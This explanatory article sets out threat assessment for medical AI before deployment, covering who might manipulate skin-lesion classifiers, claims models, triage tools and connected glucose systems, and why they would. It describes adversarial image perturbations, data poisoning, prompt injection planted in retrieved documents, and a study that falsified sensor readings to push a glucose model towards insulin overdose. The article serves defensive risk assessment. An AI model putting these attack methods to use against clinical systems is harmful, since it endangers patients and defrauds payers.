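# Threat assessment before deploying medical AI: who could attack a system, and why

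## What is a threat assessment for medical AI?

A threat assessment for medical AI is a structured judgement of who might attack a system, why, how, and how likely the attack is to go unnoticed. The system's developer or the institution adopting it can make this judgement before the system is used on patients. For example, a health insurer might pay for the removal of a mole only if a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, labels a photograph of the mole malignant. If the dermatologist who is paid for the removal also takes the photograph, they have a financial motive to get a malignant label and control over the image that determines it. This is true even if the classifier is excellent and the insurer has tested it on thousands of moles.

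The case comes from Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They invented the insurer's classifier but based the motive on a real Florida dermatologist, whom a court had recently sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than three thousand unnecessary surgical procedures.

The way American medicine is paid for helps explain why the photograph matters so much. Clinicians and hospitals are the providers, and private insurers and public programmes are the payers. After treating a patient, the provider sends the payer a claim, which is a request for payment that lists the diagnosis and treatment in standard codes. These codes are very specific (there is one for a follow-up visit after being sucked into a jet engine), and the payment often depends on which ones appear. Some treatments also need prior authorisation, which means the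 payer must approve them before it will cover them. Dermatology in the United States mostly runs on fee for service, so each extra procedure brings extra income. Providers therefore earn more from expensive codes, while payers save money on cheaper ones. Some providers resort to upcoding, which is billing for a costlier service or a more severe diagnosis than the care justified. Payers have responded with automated fraud detectors that increasingly rely on machine learning, so much of what a doctor writes in a patient's record now becomes input to another organisation's model.

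### Threats, vulnerabilities and accidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use. The mole classifier has an obvious one, because invisibly small changes to a photograph can flip its label. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that an organisation's vulnerabilities also lie in its governance, business processes and suppliers. On that view, the more serious weakness in the dermatology case is the payment rule, which lets the beneficiary provide the evidence. Retraining the classifier would not fix that weakness.

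A vulnerability becomes a threat only when someone has the motive and the means to use it. If the same classifier were used in a course for dermatology students, where no payment depends on the label, the weakness would remain but the threat would more or less disappear. A threat actor is a person or organisation that might manipulate the system. *Appendix B*, a cybersecurity glossary from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, defines an adversary as any individual, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. This broad definition is useful because the word "attacker" suggests an outsider breaking in, while the dermatologist has a licence, a login and a contract with the insurer.

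NIST's guide defines risk as a function of the harm an attack would do and how likely the attack is. Medical AI usually has no record of past attacks from which to estimate likelihood, so assessors have to use how easy the attack would be instead.

A lot of harm from medical AI involves no threat actor. For example, a mole classifier may make more errors at a clinic whose patients are older or have darker skin than the people in its training data, a mismatch researchers call dataset shift. NIST's glossary entry for threat source covers both the deliberate exploitation of a weakness and situations that trigger one by accident. A threat assessment covers only the deliberate kind, as does NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which excludes ordinary inaccuracy.

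The split is useful in practice because routine testing gives very little information about attacks. Routine testing estimates how often a model errs on data like the data it will meet in use, and a hospital worried about dataset shift can repeat the test on its own patients. But adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs and do not arise from random noise, as Finlayson and colleagues explain, so a test set of ordinary photographs will almost never contain one. A model can score very well and still fail on every image that someone has engineered against it. The errors a competent attacker causes also all favour the attacker, whereas errors from a shifted population are not chosen to benefit anyone.

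Four kinds of attack come up often in this field, including adversarial inputs and data poisoning. An adversarial input is data that someone has chosen or altered to make a model give the output they want, like the doctored mole photograph. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model errs in the way the attacker intended.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots and note-writing tools. The attacker puts text in the model's input that the model follows as an instruction, either by typing it in directly or by planting it in a document or web page that the system later retrieves. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the security of health-care AI, lists the planted version as an emerging danger for medical agents, which are systems that look things up and act on their own. Finally, in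 data theft, the attacker queries the model or gains access to its internals to recover patient information from the training data or to copy the model itself, without changing the model's answers.

### From a preprint to a set of questions

Samuel Finlayson, then in the MD-PhD programme of Harvard and MIT, and three colleagues released the 2018 paper as a preprint, before formal publication. They wrote it for machine-learning researchers, who at the time thought much more about attacks on self-driving cars than about hospitals, and they supported their argument about incentives with demonstration attacks on three medical image classifiers. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, recalls that readers objected by email and on Twitter, and that some doubted anyone would carry out such an attack. The team then joined with Jonathan Zittrain and John Bowers of Harvard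 Law School and Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab. Their second paper moved from images towards insurance claims, because that was where the industry already used most of its machine learning.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues published that second paper, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, in *Science* in March 2019. They conceded that no one had yet found a cutting-edge attack in health care, but they did find a great deal of cruder behaviour with the same structure. They call upcoding "rampant" and cite evidence that some physicians report exaggerated anaesthesia times. In their most telling example, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised providers not to bill the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because payers were likely to reject that combination. It advised billing instead for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure.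 Every code on the resulting claim is true, but the provider has still selected inputs to get a particular output from the payer's system.

The *Science* paper then uses moles to illustrate how such fraud might develop. If an insurer demands a photograph that a classifier confirms as melanoma, a fraudster would first send a picture of another patient's mole. The insurer would respond with audits, or with technical checks that the picture belongs to the right patient. Invisibly altering the real photograph would become worthwhile only after that, because the altered picture still shows the right patient's skin. The paper adds that some manipulators would mean well. A physician certain that a patient needs an opioid and that the insurer's risk model will refuse it might type in whatever phrases or codes secure approval. A company running a drug trial might nudge borderline results for a product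 it believes will save lives.

The billing examples show that people in health care already shape data to influence automated decisions and have reasons to continue, but not that they will adopt sophisticated methods. The mole story depends on insurers first blocking easier methods, so it is a mistake for an assessor to worry about invisible noise while a provider can still submit someone else's photograph.

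The *Science* article leaves open when to act against adversarial inputs. It describes what Zittrain had earlier called the procrastination principle, the internet designers' habit of leaving a problem unsolved until its time had come. Acting early might head the problem off, but it might also lock medicine into inaccurate threat models and clumsy regulation. The article rejects holding back vulnerable algorithms until someone makes them robust, because this could do patients more harm than good. It favours small steps, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard research centre to which Zittrain and Bowers belonged, stressed in its summary of the article that purely technical fixes would not be enough for the foreseeable future, and that the stakeholders, their interests and the controls on the process mattered as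 much.

Locking in a wrong threat model is a greater worry for rules that bind a whole industry than for an assessment of a single system, which an institution can revise if it turns out to be mistaken. Finlayson's FAQ proposed questions for assessing a single system. The most important is whether the incentives of the person who develops or hosts the algorithm differ from those of the person who sends data into it. If they do, the institution should ask whether it is prepared for suppliers who craft their data to get the result they want. If it is considering a model hardened against such data, it must also ask how much accuracy it would lose, since hardening tends to reduce accuracy.

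Finlayson expected that in many settings no one would have an incentive to manipulate the system. For example, a hospital that uses a classifier to decide which of its own scans a radiologist should read first supplies the images and runs the model, so it gains nothing by fooling the model. Finlayson also set the threat assessment questions beside others unrelated to attackers, such as which population the model learned from and whether the data have changed since, so that manipulation would be considered along with these other concerns. Finlayson and his *Science* co-authors had spoken with senior decision-makers at hospitals and insurers who were investing heavily in machine learning, and found that most did not know adversarial examples existed.

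Asking about incentives in this way works well for the mole classifier because only two parties are involved, one supplying data and one running the model. Other systems involve more. When a language model reads referral letters or web pages, the clinician who opens the document may be honest, while a stranger wrote the text that causes the harm. The party that runs the model or pays for what it recommends can also have something to gain. The 2018 preprint describes an insurer that must cover eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and that secretly alters mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. An assessor therefore has to extend Finlayson's question to everyone who can affect the data before it reaches the model, including the operator.

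### Three steps, taken before launch

The nearest thing in the literature to a procedure comes from Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. Most of their paper reports experiments on how well an attack built against one model carries over to another. Towards the end they advise developers to consider the environment in which a system will work and to check two conditions about its users, and they recommend protective measures for any system that meets both. In order, that gives three steps:

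1. Describe the setting: who supplies each input, who runs the model, who checks the result, and what decision follows from it.
2. Judge whether users have a motive, financial or otherwise, to manipulate the output, and whether they could manipulate the input without anyone detecting it.
3. If both are true and the risk is significant, decide on measures, with most care where the output sways clinical or financial decisions.

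The substance is theirs. The numbering is a synthesis, and so are the details under the first step, which draw on Finlayson's questions.

An attacker needs both motive and opportunity. In the mole case, fee for service gives the dermatologist a motive, and borderline moles make an attack hard to detect because experts disagree about them, so a reviewer has no definite answer to check the photograph against. If the dermatologist no longer handled the photograph, for example because a separate imaging clinic sent it straight to the insurer, the motive would remain but most of the opportunity would be gone.

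Bortsova and colleagues wrote only for developers of image analysis systems and considered only users as attackers. But their two conditions don't depend on images, and a hospital buying a system can check them as well as the manufacturer can, often better, because the hospital knows who earns what. It is therefore reasonable to extend their outline to claims software, language models and outside attackers, though they didn't propose this themselves.

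A harder problem is that their conditions are either met or not, so they don't measure how serious a risk is. Many clinical systems have some user with a motive and some chance of escaping notice, and an institution that used the full range of defences in every such case would soon run out of money and patience. NIST's guide adds the missing measure. It describes risk management as a cycle of framing, assessing, responding to and monitoring risk, and the assessment stage includes estimating how much harm would follow and how likely it is. The word "significant" in the third step refers to that estimate.

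NIST says a risk assessment can inform decisions such as whether to authorise a system at all, how to connect it to other systems, and which suppliers and security controls to choose. An institution makes most of those decisions once, at the start, so the assessment should come before launch. At that stage, the insurer in the mole case can write into its contracts who takes the photograph, how it is sent and who may edit it before it arrives. A year later, when hundreds of practices are sending in pictures from their own cameras, the insurer would have to renegotiate to change any of those terms.

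Delay does even more harm with hospital software because it is slow to change. It is often part of a large proprietary system that covers the whole enterprise. Finlayson and colleagues give diagnostic codes as an example. In 2013, most hospitals still used a 1978 edition of the codes, although its successor had come out in 1990. By an estimate they cite, conversion cost major health centres up to $20 million each and could take as long as 15 years. They conclude that a vulnerability in medical software, once installed, is likely to persist for years.

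NIST treats any risk assessment as valid only for a limited time, because systems, their uses and the threats to them all change. If the insurer later uses the same mole classifier to decide prior authorisation for an expensive melanoma drug, the drug's manufacturer gains an interest in the label that it did not have at launch, and someone has to repeat the assessment.

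## What does the clinical setting change?

Describing the setting comes first because later judgements about motive, opportunity and harm all depend on what surrounds the model. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, advise clinics to map the whole clinical process before rating the risk of any step in it. They work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital and borrow the method from radiation oncology, where bad outcomes often come from the workflow and the machine itself has done nothing wrong. For a threat assessment, the map consists of the answers to seven questions:

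1. Who supplies each input?
2. Who handles it on its way to the model?
3. What decision does the output drive?
4. Who gains or loses by that decision?
5. Does a human review the output, and with what information?
6. What can the system do by itself?
7. Which devices and software does it connect to?

The list is a synthesis of the Bern group's process map, Finlayson's questions about incentives and research on connected devices.

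### The questions applied to a working system

One example is DERM, a skin-lesion classifier from the London company Skin Analytics. NICE, which advises England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) on new technology, sets out how the service may use DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). After a general practitioner (GP) refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, someone photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens and uploads the picture to the company's platform. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with written advice. If it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

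DERM uses the patient's clinical history as well as the photograph, according to *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), so the patient and the GP both supply part of its input. Services also get a discount for sending biopsy results back to the company. NICE describes the algorithm as fixed, so those results do not alter the model in use. But if the company trained a later version on them, the assessor would also have to consider data poisoning.

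More people can handle data along the way than appear on the official list of users. In the interview *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven explains that hospitals relax some controls because delay can harm patients. Ward computers, for example, stay logged in for an entire shift.

A threat assessment should record more about human review than whether it exists. Earnshaw and colleagues followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at an NHS trust in north-west England, where a dermatologist checked every discharge that DERM proposed. Excluding images that DERM could not read, reviewers checked 311 cases, discharged 231 and sent 80 to a clinic. Biopsies then found four cancers among lesions that DERM had called benign. Those were ordinary errors, but a benign label caused by an attacker would have had to pass the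 same review.

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that all 18 trusts in the South East of England began adopting DERM in October 2026, with the power to discharge patients whom no dermatologist has seen. The product is the same, but a false benign label can now send a patient home. The effect of a false label can differ even between two patients in one clinic, because NICE tells services to have a professional review the result for people with black or brown skin.

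Whether a reviewer catches an attack also depends on what they can see. A remote reviewer works from the same photograph as the model, so they may notice a wrong label on the right picture but will probably miss a picture of the wrong mole, which a dermatologist examining the patient would catch. At the trust that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, clinicians saw DERM's diagnosis but not the probabilities behind it. DERM is designed to favour the more serious possibility, and its label matched the laboratory's exact diagnosis in only 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions. A dermatologist used to its false alarms has little reason to suspect an attack when another one appears.

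A hospital cannot answer every threat-assessment question from its own knowledge. Mercolli and colleagues want vendors to state the threat model they tested against (the attacker's assumed goals, knowledge and capabilities) and to share the test results with clinics. Without that information, they argue, a clinic has to assume the worst about the software.

### One classifier in four settings

If a hospital, an insurer, an app company and a drug manufacturer all license the same skin-lesion classifier, they all get the same technical weakness, but they use the classifier in different settings. Finlayson and colleagues built a skin-lesion classifier that was right on 87.6% of ordinary images and on none of them after the team altered the images with full knowledge of the model. General-purpose chatbots are no more robust. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, cut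 the accuracy of three of them from about 60% to almost zero by adding one misleading word to the image or its file data.

| Setting | Who supplies the picture | What the label decides | Who else examines the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The dermatologist who wants the opinion | Nothing directly | The same dermatologist |
| Condition for payment | The dermatologist who bills for the removal | Whether the insurer pays | Nobody on the insurer's side |
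| Home app | The patient | Whether the patient seeks care | Nobody, unless the patient goes to a doctor |
| Outcome of a drug trial | Clinics taking part in the trial | Whether the drug seems to work | Trial clinicians, whose opinion may not count towards the result |

The classifier's vulnerability to attack matters least when a dermatologist uses it for a second opinion. The dermatologist gains nothing by fooling it, so the likely attacker is someone else with access to the hospital's systems. That attack would work only if the dermatologist, who is looking at the actual mole, believed the false label.

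That protection depends on the specialist's skill. In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024) describes it as the first AI skin-cancer device for non-specialists. It analyses scattered light instead of a photograph, but the doctor's position is similar. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, the device cleared only 20.7% to 32.5% of benign lesions in its main trial, but when it cleared a lesion, it was right 98.1% of the time. A family doctor would therefore not find a false instruction to refer unusual, and would have good reason to believe a false all-clear.

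The insurer's likely attacker is the dermatologist who bills for the removal. The weakness matters a great deal here because the photograph is the insurer's main evidence.

A person who photographs a mole with a home smartphone app such as SkinVision wants a true answer, so an attacker would have to be a third party with access to the phone. This is conceivable, since Preuveneers told Zorz that he would no longer treat a patient's phone as a trusted device because of all the other software running on it. But few people have a reason to mislead one particular person about one mole, so the weakness matters little here, even though no clinician is present to notice an attack. If a high-risk result earned the user something, such as a quick appointment, the weakness would matter more, and the patient would become the likely attacker.

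In the drug trial, the likely attacker is the company that owns the drug. Finlayson and colleagues imagined this for chest scans, where an algorithm might measure whether tumours had shrunk. A skin version would be a trial of a cream for suspicious moles that counts how many moles the classifier labels benign after treatment. The company wants benign labels, whereas the dermatologist who bills the insurer wants malignant ones. The company also doesn't need to change any particular patient's result, since a small shift across hundreds of borderline pictures would be enough.

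The stakes are high. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval, and a false result would mislead doctors treating patients who were never in the trial. Blinding gives some protection. If the person altering the images does not know who received the drug, shifting every label towards benign makes the placebo look better too.

### When the weak point is a connected device

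Connected equipment is easy to overlook because it often comes from a different manufacturer. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues examined how much this equipment affects security in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024). The team, from the University of British Columbia and the National Research Council Canada, picked 20 of the 521 machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2022, covering 13 medical specialties. Half were software that users install on their own equipment, and half came with dedicated hardware. Some were for hospitals and others for patients at home.

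For each device, the team identified the type of algorithm from the manufacturer's summary filed with the FDA or, failing that, from the manufacturer's website. They then searched the research literature for attacks on that type of algorithm. They rated the worst harm from a wrong output as potentially fatal if the device was used in emergencies that left an expert no time to check the output. Eight devices received that rating, and the team judged that two more could blind patients. The rule doesn't seem to explain every rating, since two of the eight are laboratory tests for cancer, which are rarely used in emergencies.

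The team then looked for published security flaws in the cameras, monitors and scanners that work with each device, and listed some for nine of the 20 devices. Their clearest example is IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. Its developers had assessed the security of their software, but the photographs come from a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer. Windows 7 has known flaws, at least one of which the vendor had decided not to fix. Someone who took over that computer could alter the photographs before the software received them.

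The setting also affects which attacks are plausible. Hospital equipment collects data from many patients, so an intruder who controlled it for long enough could poison the data for a later round of training. An attack on a home device exposes fewer patients, but no clinician is there to question a strange result. An attacker must be within Bluetooth or infrared range to exploit some flaws, but can exploit others over the internet.

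Elnawawy and colleagues' main case is a system that helps people with diabetes manage their blood glucose. A sensor on the body sends readings by Bluetooth to a phone app, which passes them to a model on a remote server. The model predicts the patient's glucose for the next 30 or 60 minutes, and the app then recommends an insulin dose or sends it to a pump. The team assumed that the server and pump were secure and that the attacker knew nothing about the model's inner workings. The attacker could change the sensor's readings on their way to the phone, and could read but not change other data on the phone, such as meals and past doses. The attacker wanted the model to predict high glucose in a patient whose level was normal or low, because the resulting dose of insulin would push it dangerously lower.

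The attack often worked, though its success rate varied widely between patients. When fasting glucose was normal, the model wrongly predicted high glucose in 67.4% of cases for the most resistant patient and in every case for the most susceptible. When glucose was low after a meal, the model made the same error in 28% to 100% of cases, depending on the patient.

The paper emphasizes how the flaws combine. An attacker with permission to read data on the phone can see what the patient has eaten and injected, which helps in choosing false readings that the model will accept as plausible. That permission looks like a minor problem when someone assesses the phone alone.

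The experiment showed a weakness in the connection more than in machine learning. The attacker replaced true readings with high ones, and the model reasonably predicted high glucose from them. An ordinary dose calculator would probably have made the same mistake. This makes the finding more useful to an assessor, because a more robust model would not have helped much.

The study has several limits:

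- The team guessed the algorithm of six of the 20 devices, by looking for published models that did a similar job.
- A published attack on one type of algorithm does not prove that a particular product is vulnerable, as the authors acknowledge.
- The commercial glucose app's model is secret, so they attacked a published substitute, using data from six patients.
- They did not attack a real device, and they measured wrong predictions, from which they inferred the overdose.

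### What existing risk-assessment methods miss

Elnawawy and colleagues also compared established ways of rating security risks. They wanted a method that covered how much damage an attack could do, how easy it is, how many people it affects, how easy it is to detect and how easy the flaw is to repair. None covered all five. DREAD, a rating scheme from Microsoft, came closest and lacked only ease of repair. STRIDE, also from Microsoft, sorts threats into six types. Every way of altering a glucose reading would fall under "tampering", wherever in the chain the change took place. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws, would score an outage of the glucose system like an outage of a website. FDA guidance on device security focused on network connections, so it missed physical interference with a sensor.

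Their main complaint is that these methods, including failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), examine components one at a time and do not follow a flaw from one component into the next. In FMEA, assessors list how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. But Mercolli and colleagues recommend FMEA for medical AI, combined with the process map and with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a harmful outcome back to every combination of causes. Assessors who combine them can trace a false reading from sensor to pump, if the sensor is on the map. In their own worked example, Mercolli and colleagues leave out data transfer problems for simplicity and assume that nobody attacks on purpose, so anyone who copied it unchanged would miss the glucose attack.

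The paper reports that more than 80% of the manufacturers either gave no information about a security assessment or used an inadequate method. The figure is based on public documents, so it may miss work that manufacturers did not publish. A hospital still has good reason to ask the manufacturer which connected equipment it tested.

### Where the scarce good is an appointment

Dermatologists earn more from each removal under fee-for-service medicine, but not when they are salaried in a tax-funded system. Such systems are short of specialists' time. NICE reports that British dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Patients on the urgent pathway should have an answer within 28 days, while the general dermatology backlog in England was 441,000 appointments in July 2024. A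 label of "suspicious" therefore benefits a patient by moving them closer to the front of the queue.

That makes patients, and GPs acting for them, more likely to manipulate the system than in the insurer's case, and they can do it with words. In 2017, NHS bodies in north-west London dropped a planned pilot of a symptom-checking app from the company Babylon after focus groups warned that some people might game it to get a GP appointment. HSJ, a magazine for health-service managers, first quoted a statement in a board paper that patients had manipulated the system in a test. The NHS bodies later withdrew that statement as incorrect, so the episode is evidence that people worried about manipulation, not that it happened.

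GP practices already base some of their triage on what patients write about themselves. In *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) spoke to 20 practitioners and 21 patients about the online forms that British practices must now offer. Practitioners found it harder to judge urgency when a form contained too little information, and many said that some patients sent repeated requests because the forms were so easy to use. Practice staff read those forms, but software is taking over some of this triage. In *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, Stan (2026) reports that AI in the NHS App will direct patients to GPs, pharmacies or emergency departments and should reach 200,000 people in its first year.

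The harm also falls on different people. An unnecessary removal costs the insurer money and leaves the patient with a scar. A false urgent label delays another patient's care, and NICE notes that urgent referrals already hold up care for people with painful inflammatory skin disease. An assessor who considers only the patient in the photograph would miss the harm to other patients.

Institutions in a tax-funded system can gain from the opposite error. According to Stanciuc, Skin Analytics estimates that DERM could let the South East discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early and free 13,500 consultant hours a year. Earnshaw and colleagues report that each trust can adjust how cautious the algorithm is, but they describe no misuse of this setting. A manager under pressure to shorten the waiting list could get more benign labels by changing it, without altering any photographs. The description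 of the setting should name who may change it and who must be told when it changes.

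## Who would want to manipulate the system?

After describing the setting, the assessor knows who can affect the system and can ask what each of them would gain from a wrong output. Chang and colleagues list the main candidates in health care: patients, practitioners, outside organisations such as insurers, cloud companies, researchers, rival firms and criminals, with hostile states as a special case. Their list has no separate entry for the company that makes the clinical software. This is a serious gap, because one such company has admitted taking money to influence what doctors prescribe.

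Most motives fall into five groups. The first is gain, usually money but sometimes an earlier appointment or a prescription. The second is helping a patient, and the third is saving oneself work or escaping blame. The fourth is sabotage, which means making the system fail or hurt someone, and the fifth is spying to get the information inside it. These motives often mix, as when a surgeon exaggerates a diagnosis so that an insurer will pay for an operation. The surgeon may well be helping the patient, but also collects the fee.

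### Clinicians and hospitals

Some clinicians who manipulate payers' systems are ordinary criminals. Chang and colleagues cite a case in which US prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses.

*Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard fraud, which is planned, from soft fraud, in which someone takes an opportunity that comes up, for example by overstating their injuries after a real car accident. Soft fraud is more common, so an assessor who looks only for people capable of planning a crime will miss most of the problem. A hospital's billing staff might never invent a patient, but they might start choosing the more expensive of two defensible codes once they notice that the payer's software always accepts it.

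### How many doctors bend insurers' rules?

Wynia et al. (2000), in *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, surveyed a random national sample of 1,124 practising American physicians by mail in 1998, and 720 (64%) replied. The questionnaire covered three tactics for getting an insurer to pay for care the doctor considered necessary: exaggerating how ill the patient was, changing the diagnosis on the bill, and reporting signs or symptoms the patient did not have. In the previous year, 39% of the doctors had used at least one "sometimes" or more often. According to Relias Media's *Study*, a news report on the findings, 28% had exaggerated, 24% had changed a diagnosis and 10% had made up signs or symptoms.

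The 39% leaves out doctors who used the tactics "rarely", because Wynia et al. grouped them with those who never did. Of the doctors who did use them, 54% said they were doing so more often than five years earlier.

How far doctors will go seems to depend on what the patient needs. Apgar (2000), in *Is Lying to Insurance Companies Acceptable?*, summarises a survey in which Freeman and associates asked physicians whether they would deceive an insurer to secure care. As many as 58% were willing to submit deceptive documents for a heart bypass or other treatment of a life-threatening condition, but only 2.5% would do so for cosmetic nose surgery, according to Los Angeles Times' *Doctors in Study Back Lying to Aid HMO Patients*. (HMOs, or health maintenance organisations, are insurers that restrict which care they cover.)

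Later surveys are hard to compare with these because their questions differed. *Would you fib for your patient?* (Robeznieks, 2005) describes a study in which only about one physician in ten approved of gaming the system to get patients necessary treatment. In a 2018 survey by the medical news site Medscape, 78% said it was never warranted to overstate a patient's condition to an insurer (summarised in Advisory Board, 2018). That share had been fairly steady for at least a decade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Emotional situations with patients, money*.

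These figures do not necessarily contradict the 39%, since people sometimes do things they disapprove of, and many doctors may not regard a favourable choice of words as overstatement. One family physician in the Medscape survey said that "the coding is often ambiguous". Medical Economics' *managed care can lying be good medicine* describes a magazine survey in which one doctor reported that, after 45 minutes, a clerk said the word "headache" would get a CT scan approved, "so that's what we settled on". If software makes the decision and answers at once, doctors can find the word that works much faster.

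The same magazine found large differences between specialties. Among internists, 32% admitted to misstating diagnoses, compared with 10% of paediatricians. Wynia suggested that internists treat more patients covered by Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, and so deal with more of its rules. An assessor should therefore be wary of applying an average for all doctors to a system that only one specialty will use.

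*Influence of Prior Authorization Requirements on Provider Clinical Decision-Making* (2023) is the later survey most relevant to medical AI, because it concerns prior authorisation for drugs, a decision that an insurer could hand to a model. Of the prescribers who responded in October 2020, 26% said they changed diagnoses to make authorisation easier. But the researchers emailed 100,000 prescribers and only 1.2% replied. Reweighting the answers to match the people contacted on characteristics such as age and specialty barely changed the results. The researchers acknowledge that people with a grievance about prior authorisation had more reason to answer, which is the most likely bias, and reweighting cannot correct for it.

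*Prior Authorization of Medication and Its Influence on Provider Behavior* (Salzbrenner, Scheier and Qiu, 2025) mentions an earlier survey of 326 psychiatrists. More than half said they had at least occasionally changed a diagnosis or falsified the list of drugs a patient had already tried. The list matters because insurers often require patients to try cheaper drugs first.

None of these surveys gives a reliable rate for doctors today, but they make it unsafe to assume a model will receive neutral input when it decides whether a doctor can give a treatment the doctor believes in.

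### Why well-meant manipulation matters

A doctor who words a record so that an algorithm approves a needed drug probably does not consider this fraud. The American Academy of Family Physicians quotes Wynia's team as saying that such doctors may see what they do as covert advocacy for patients "and even a professional obligation". Some of the public agree, including 26% of prospective jurors in UChicago Medicine's *Study shows public support for doctors who deceive insurers* (2003), who thought a physician should mislead an insurer to get care paid for.

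Threats of prosecution may therefore have little effect on her. Wynia et al. found no significant link between how much doctors worried about prosecution for fraud and whether they used the three tactics (P = .34, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time). They concluded that "enforcement of fraud and abuse statutes will not alleviate this". Petersen's *Health Fraud or "Covert Advocacy"?* quotes this line with approval.

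The data support a weaker conclusion, because doctors who bend the rules have more reason to worry about prosecution, which could hide a real deterrent effect in a survey where everyone is questioned only once. The finding is still a good reason not to rely on the threat of prosecution alone for protection.

Other factors did predict who used the tactics. Doctors who believed that gaming the system was necessary for good care had 3.67 times the odds of using them, and those whose patients had asked them to deceive an insurer had 2.44 times the odds. The tactics were also more common among doctors who felt short of time and those with many patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, which uses the same 720 replies, concludes that personal values only partly explain doctors' behaviour,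 and that they are also responding to competing pressures from patients, purchasers and workload.

An assessor should judge the motive to manipulate a system by how often it refuses care that doctors consider necessary, as well as by how much money is involved. If an insurer's model wrongly refuses many requests, honest doctors will have a reason to work around it.

Well-meant manipulation may not involve a false statement. For example, the Endocrine Society has advised leaving metabolic syndrome off the bill for patients with obesity. Finlayson and colleagues note that this arguably serves both the patients who want coverage and the doctors who get paid, and that it can achieve the same result as upcoding without overt fraud.

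They also give the example of a hypothetical model that reads a patient's notes and rates the risk of opioid abuse. The rating falls from high to low when someone replaces "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence". The new wording describes much the same patient, so a rule against false records would be hard to apply.

### Saving work and escaping blame

Some people falsify records mainly because the honest process takes too long. In the 2020 survey of prescribers, the burden of prior authorisation on a respondent's practice was the best predictor of changing diagnoses, though all the predictors together explained only about 10% of the variation. Salzbrenner and colleagues later sorted the same respondents into four groups by their experience of prior authorisation. The largest group (39% of respondents) reported trouble on almost every measure, such as denials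 over dosing and insurers failing to tell them about decisions, and changed diagnoses more often than the other groups.

Doctors also misrepresent facts when no insurer is involved. *Are surgeons and anesthesiologists lying to each other or gaming the system?*, a survey of both professions, suggests that when they misrepresent facts to each other around an operation, they mostly do so for what they see as the patient's good. They may partly learn this in training, since 36% of anesthesiologists and 8% of surgeons said they had seen their own teachers do it. A hospital that wants AI to schedule operations or judge fitness for surgery should therefore consider its own staff as possible threat actors, even if nobody's pay depends on the output.

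Staff might also manipulate a system to avoid blame, though there is less evidence for this motive. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse, and managers investigate every warning that a nurse ignored. A nurse who expects a false alarm could enter slightly healthier observations to prevent the warning and avoid an investigation. No one makes money from this, but it could suppress a warning about a patient who really is getting worse.

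### Where software rations care

Exaggerating one patient's need can delay another's care. Transplants are the clearest case, because organs are scarce and offers depend on data that the transplant centre supplies.

Someone might also manipulate records to keep patients from receiving care. In a case that reached the courts in 2026, prosecutors accuse a former transplant physician at Memorial Hermann in Houston of falsifying patient records so that some liver transplant candidates would not receive organ offers, according to *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026). The accusation is unproven and doesn't involve AI, but it suggests that an assessor should look for records that make patients seem less suitable for care as well as records that exaggerate their need. Records that make patients seem less suitable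 may be harder to discover, since a patient who is waiting for an organ expects long periods without an offer.

There is less evidence that patients game online triage. Neither the Babylon episode nor the repeated requests to GP practices showed that patients had deceived anyone, so an assessor should record such gaming as a plausible threat without a firm precedent.

### Payers

Chang and colleagues think that organisations such as insurers may have the strongest financial incentive, but that they usually have little access to the models and would need to work with someone else. This fairly describes an insurer that wants to influence a hospital's model, but an insurer that runs its own authorisation model can simply change the threshold to refuse more requests.

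Complaints about payers' data predate the current models. In the same issue that covered Wynia's survey, AAFP reported that the American Medical Association (AMA) and New York's state medical society had accused an HMO of using flawed data to set its reimbursements. This is a weak precedent because the accusers represent the doctors who wanted higher payments.

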